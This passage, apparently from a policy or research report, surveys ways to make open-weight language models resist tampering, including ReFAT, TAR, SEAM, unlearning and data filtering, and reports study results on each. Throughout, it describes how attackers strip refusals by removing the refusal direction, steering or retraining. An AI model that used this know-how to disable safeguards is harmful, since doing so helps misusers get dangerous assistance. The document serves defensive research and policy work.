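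The Commission's indicative threshold for the computing power used in a modification is a third of what the developer used to train the original model. If the modifier can't know or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models.

Removing refusals takes far less than this. A common estimate of training compute is

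$$C \approx 6PT$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of tokens in the training text. Even the lowest substitute threshold, about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, would correspond to training an 8-billion-parameter model on roughly 700 billion more tokens. The refusal-direction approach requires no retraining, and steering doesn't even change the weights.

The threshold makes sense for its main purpose, which is to spare businesses that adapt a model to their own documents or language from taking on all the duties of a developer. But it is a poor measure of changes to safety, because removing a model's refusals can take almost no computing power, while a harmless change such as improving its Finnish can take a great deal. Lowering the threshold enough to cover refusal removal would also cover nearly every harmless adaptation.

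Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk. A clearer rule would compare how the model responds to harmful requests before and after the change. It would need exceptions for safety testing, and it would be easiest to enforce against companies that sell access to altered models, because they have customers, bank accounts and servers that authorities can find. If someone alters a model at home for private use, the authorities may learn about it only after that person has used the model to commit a crime.

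## Building safeguards that survive changes to the model

Restricting tools and altered copies leaves the original model as vulnerable as before. A developer can also change the model before release so that knowing one of its features helps less in removing its safeguards. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the model. Some methods for increasing it make refusal harder to switch off, while others are meant to leave the model without dangerous knowledge.

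### Spreading refusal across the model

Refusal in many chat models depends largely on one direction, so an obvious defence is to train the model to refuse without it. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, called their version of this ReFAT. Its training objective is roughly

$$L = p\,L_{\text{refuse}}(h - r) + (1-p)\,L_{\text{refuse}}(h) + L_{\text{help}}(h)$$

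Here $h$ is the model's activations, $r$ is the refusal feature, and $p$ is the share of harmful requests on which the researchers suppress that feature. Each $L$ is small when the model gives the intended answer. The first term trains the model to refuse harmful requests with the feature suppressed, and the second trains it to refuse them with the feature intact. The third term covers harmless requests, because without it the model could achieve a low loss by refusing everything.

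The refusal feature's direction changes as training updates the weights, so Yu and colleagues recalculated it every four steps. Otherwise, training could have kept suppressing the old direction after the model had started using a new one.

Three chat models were trained on 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones, and another 150 harmless ones that sound dangerous. The table shows how often the models answered harmful requests when the refusal feature was missing, and their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

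| Model | Harmful answers, original model | Harmful answers, ordinary refusal training | Harmful answers, ReFAT | MMLU, original and ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% | 65.9 and 65.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% | 58.9 and 58.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% | 52.0 and 52.4 |

ReFAT reduced general ability only slightly. Mistral answered fewer of the harmless requests that sound dangerous (88.4%, down from 92.4%), but ordinary refusal training had the same effect. ReFAT also takes little extra compute, since it runs the model only about 50% more often than ordinary refusal training does.

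ReFAT also helps against jailbreak prompts. Yu and colleagues found that four kinds of jailbreak shifted a model's activations in much the same way as suppressing the refusal feature. On Gemma, ReFAT reduced the success rate of one automated kind from 61.4% to 11.6%. Some of the jailbreaks that still worked got the model to respond in Italian or slang, probably because the researchers had calculated the feature from ordinary English instructions.

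These results show robustness to the change that the models were trained to withstand. None of the attacks in the study retrained the model.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed the wording of refusals instead. "Abliteration" is a common name for removing the refusal direction. They suspected that refusal is easy to isolate because chat models nearly always refuse in the same few words. GPT-4o wrote longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts, each with a neutral overview of the topic, a clear refusal and an ethical reason for it. The researchers mixed these with 5,711 ordinary instructions and answers, and trained three small chat models on the result. They then tested the models on 550 harmful questions:

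| Model | Refusals after the attack, original model | Refusals after the attack, explained-refusal model | MMLU, original model | MMLU, explained-refusal model | MMLU, explained-refusal model after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 47.5 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.6 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 60.9 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

In normal use, the training lowered these models' MMLU scores by about one point. The attack damaged their other abilities more than it damaged the original models', and 11% of the altered Llama model's answers were incoherent. This damage is a second kind of protection, because anyone who got past the refusals would have a worse model. It also makes the first result harder to interpret, because the language model that scored the answers as safe or unsafe may have counted some garbled ones as refusals.

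Abu Shairah and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work on defending against this attack, although Yu and colleagues had published a defense the previous year. The main results from Abu Shairah and colleagues therefore don't show which defense works better.

### Several ways to refuse

Having several refusal directions makes refusal more robust if any one of them is enough to trigger it, but less robust if all of them are needed. Suppose a model has three refusal directions and an attacker has an independent 50% chance of suppressing each one. The attack succeeds $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$ of the time if any one direction is enough, and $1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$ of the time if the model needs all three.

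*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for the second arrangement. A lock fails closed if it stays locked when the power goes out. In each round, the method finds a direction that the model depends on for refusal, then trains the model to refuse without that direction or any found in earlier rounds, while keeping it helpful on harmless requests. This encourages a new refusal mechanism that works when the earlier ones are missing. ReFAT, by comparison, mainly strengthens the existing mechanism.

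Real mechanisms are unlikely to be fully independent, since they share most of the model's layers. A good SAE suite might also help an attacker find several of them faster. This defence therefore makes any single published feature less useful to an attacker, but it could make a large, well-labelled collection more useful.

These methods require further training, whereas *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes a defence that a developer can add to finished weights using a small set of prompts. The defence builds decoy parameters into the model, presumably so that a search for the refusal feature finds the wrong direction, and it does not slow the model down. A separate correction reduces needless refusals. A decoy is likely to work better against people who follow a standard method for removing safeguards than against someone who knows about it and looks for other directions.

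### Training against harmful retraining

Misusers can also retrain a model until it stops refusing. TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is a well-known defence that Tamirisa and colleagues proposed in 2024. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe its objective, which has roughly this form:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{refuse}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

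The model's weights are $\theta$, and $a(\theta)$ are the weights after a simulated attack $a$. At each step, the developer briefly trains the model on harmful data and measures how strongly the attacked model still prefers refusals. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the model will refuse more after the next attack. The second term keeps the model's predictions and activations on harmless text close to what they were, and $\lambda$ sets the term's importance.

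TAR takes a lot of computation because it simulates attacks. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its comparison for this reason and because it is delicate to run. The paper also cites two earlier studies in which TAR had limited success against retraining and made models less fluent and less capable. When Kuo and colleagues applied TAR to Llama 3.1 8B, the model gave harmful answers to 29% of the requests in one collection before anyone attacked it, up from 7% without TAR. In two other collections the rate fell, from 13% to 5% and from 5% to 4%.

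SEAM, another defence that Kuo and colleagues tested, is meant to make a model worse at everything if someone retrains it on harmful examples. Training changes a model's weights in the direction that most improves its performance on the training examples. SEAM shapes the model so that the direction that improves harmful answers is roughly opposite to the one that improves ordinary answers. This works only when someone retrains the model, so it doesn't protect against steering, which involves no training.

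Casper and colleagues report a large gap between what developers of such defences claim and what others find. Papers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In other researchers' tests, the best defences added after the main training lasted only several hundred training steps. Defences that lasted longer usually caused considerable damage to the model's knowledge and fluency.

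### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning methods try to remove a dangerous ability from a finished model. RMU (2024) trains the model so that its activations for ordinary text stay the same while those for dangerous text move towards a random direction. Circuit breaking has a similar aim, but it makes the activations for harmful text perpendicular to their original direction, which should scramble the information that later layers would need to write a harmful answer.

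O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Before any tampering, it suppressed answers to questions related to biological threats about as well as their own method did, with little effect on general ability. But the suppressed knowledge soon returned when they trained the models further on unrelated text. A hospital that adapted such a model to its own records could therefore undo the safeguard by accident.

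The likely reason is that unlearning, like much safety training, changes how a model uses its knowledge more than it changes the knowledge itself.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes how to prepare a model so that people can't easily use new data to teach it a capability the developer has named later on. The model should remain useful for other purposes. Most of the other defences instead protect refusals or suppress something the model has already learned.

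### Keeping knowledge out

Data filtering removes dangerous material before the model can learn from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues made a list of terms from specialised biology papers and flagged training documents that contained at least two of them. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two and passed this check. The full procedure then uses a small classifier to select which of the flagged documents to remove. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

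They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the list caught, which was 8.42% of documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder filter used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96% of documents there.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Someone who knew no biology could get 46% right by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore used one set that left out questions other models could guess from the options alone, and a second in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second set. They showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

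The effect of filtering also largely withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as defences added after training could withstand. Directly changing the filtered models' activations raised their multiple-choice scores but not their scores on the second set. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this improved the models' guessing without adding knowledge.

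Unlike refusal training, filtering dangerous material out of the training data may leave a model with no dangerous knowledge to unlock. The Safety Gap Toolkit's score multiplies a model's accuracy by its rate of compliance. Suppose a model knows 80% of some dangerous material and complies with 5% of harmful requests. Its score is $0.80 \times 0.05 = 0.04$. Removing its refusals might raise compliance to 95% and the score to 0.76. If filtering had reduced the model's knowledge to 5%, the score would be less than 0.05 even without refusals. A published refusal feature can help a misuser raise compliance, but steering can't supply facts that the model never learned.

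Someone who wants to misuse the model can still try to teach it what its training left out. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps isn't much, since anyone able to run 100 can probably run thousands. They think good training text may be harder to get. Creating WMDP's fairly harmless datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. But they don't know how good the text would need to be.

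O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite biology papers with errors, then added the results to the final training stage. This gave no clear advantage over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. The false papers may have familiarised the models with the subject enough to help them guess.

### What filtering can't keep out

Filtering toxic text is much less effective than filtering specialised knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that models other researchers had trained on text filtered for harmful content did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that writing an insult or attempting to comply with a harmful request requires no precise facts, while a difficult laboratory procedure does. A model can learn insults from many kinds of ordinary text. Filtering is therefore a poor substitute for refusal when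 the text itself does the harm, as with threats.

Filtering training data can also fail for technical subjects. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which one form of filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. They also doubt whether developers can filter out a subject like offensive hacking without making the model worse at helping to defend computers. Mistakes are costly to correct because a developer may not notice that the filter has failed until the end of a long training run.

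A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary, much like the unfiltered model. Someone who can find the right paper can read it without a model, so the model may add little, though it could still help find and combine many documents. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search the web better than beginners do, so a model ignorant of a subject may also search badly, but the researchers know of no direct test of this in large models.

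Circuit breaking partly fills this gap. Models with this defence struggled to answer even when given the summary, and combining it with filtering protected against several attacks better than either defence alone. However, no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents.

A filtered model can use new documents, which can be an advantage for a company that runs its own model. The company could keep hazardous biology out of the model and put it in a separate database for approved researchers. But an open model's developer can't control what users connect to it.

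### Using features to filter training data

Published features can help developers filter more precisely. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to have real dangerous capabilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. To find medical tokens, they used one of Google DeepMind's published Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B:

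1. Language models wrote a description of each feature and picked out the medical ones. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, Rathi and Radford had about 600.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it.
3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which at least one of the features was active. This captured whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter".
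4. They trained a small classifier on the labelled text and used it to filter the full training data.

Running the autoencoder on all the training data would have taken too much compute, so the features only supplied labels that would have been hard to get otherwise. The finished classifier had an F1 of 0.894 on web text.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power would. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The 7,000 figure appears to be an extrapolation, because their models covered only about a hundredfold range of computing power. It also measures how little medicine the model learned, and teaching it the subject afterwards would take far less than 7,000 times the effort.

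Other tests support the main result. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly worse in biology, and no worse in more distant subjects. Restoring the largest model's medical performance took 13 times as much training text after filtering as after unlearning with RMU. For both methods, the amount needed fell relative to the original training as models grew, but it fell faster for RMU. Larger models may therefore need other safeguards as well.

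One objection to filtering is that a model may need to know about a danger to refuse to help with it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model filtered by removing medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model filtered by removing whole documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

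The first model may only have had to separate familiar from unfamiliar material. It was worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could have trouble teaching it to refuse one hazardous subject but discuss another.

This work provides a reason other than monitoring to publish SAE suites. A developer could use features from an existing open model to prepare the training data for a new one, making the new model harder to misuse even after someone removed its refusals.

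Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other eukaryotes. Researchers later improved some of its dual-use abilities through further training, but without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, it is unclear how much the filter had achieved. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by training protein models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering and measuring how much computing power it takes to restore the abilities each one lost.

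*DETER* (2026) describes a method that uses the dangerous text a filter would discard during the main training, to make it harder to teach the model that subject later. Other work on such early interventions has generally found that they last longer the sooner developers introduce them.

### Repairing weakened safeguards

Ordinary further training can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) studied this in open models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length before answering. One, based on Llama, gave harmful answers to 33% of the requests in one collection and 29% in another. The most effective of three prompts reduced these rates to 17% and 1%, so the model could still behave safely. But the prompt also lowered the model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 88% to 77%.

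Li and colleagues suspected that the new reasoning mechanisms were masking the older safety mechanisms. To test this, they disabled parts of the network that were important for reasoning but not for safe answers. The models became clearly safer, whereas disabling a random 20% of the network made no difference.

This is good but not conclusive evidence, because a model that reasons badly may also be less able to write a harmful answer. Random damage doesn't rule that out because it doesn't specifically target reasoning.

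Disabling a model's reasoning would be a poor remedy, so Li and colleagues used the damaged version only as a guide. Their method, SafeReAct, trains small additions to a few layers of the full model. These additions move the model's activations towards those of the safer, damaged version on harmful requests, and keep them close to the original on reasoning problems. Nobody has to write example refusals for the training data.

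Li and colleagues report that SafeReAct made four reasoning models much safer without compromising their reasoning, and that it also worked on models adapted to other fields, including medicine. SafeReAct could not have reactivated the safety mechanisms if later training had deleted them. Detailed knowledge of a model's internals is therefore useful to defenders, who need to know what is masking a safeguard in order to restore it.

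SafeReAct repairs weakened safeguards and is not presented as a defense against deliberate tampering. A business that has adapted an open model for its customers could use it to recover refusals that the adaptation weakened, but someone who wanted the refusals gone would not apply it.

### Testing more than one kind of change

Many tests of tamper resistance cover only retraining. Kuo and colleagues found that simple changes involving no training could defeat TAR and SEAM, raising the rate of harmful answers from below 10% in most tests to between 16% and 96%. Both defences rest partly on the assumption that a misuser must teach the model to be harmful, but an ordinary model has already learned much harmful material. Kuo and colleagues also propose adding suppression of the refusal direction to the training objective, as ReFAT did. Adding this defence to existing safeguards lowered the success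 of these attacks by only 10 to 20%.

A misuser can choose the easiest method, so a safeguard's strength is

$$R = \min_a \; c(a)$$

where $c(a)$ is the cost of defeating it with method $a$. If retraining the model would cost $5,000 and another method would cost $5, then $R$ is $5. Doubling the cost of retraining would leave $R$ unchanged. A defence that withstands nine methods out of ten may sound strong, but it gives little protection once the tenth is widely known.

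Researchers have begun to test more broadly. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models, some with special defences. This helps because researchers have measured resistance in different units, including training steps, tokens and computing power. Developers of open models have been slower to adopt these tests. When Casper and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against harmful retraining before release.

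The strength of each attack matters as much as the number of attacks. *DETER* cites work in which better-chosen training settings greatly reduced the resistance that earlier papers had reported. It therefore tunes the attack first, then measures how much training the protected model needs to match an unfiltered one. This comparison also keeps a weak model from being mistaken for a safe one.

If private tests of an SAE suite show that its features make refusals easier to remove than existing methods do, the developer can train the model to refuse without relying on those features before releasing the model. If filtering the training data has kept dangerous knowledge out of the model, a successful attack on its refusals matters much less, and it is more important to test how well the model performs with documents and search tools.
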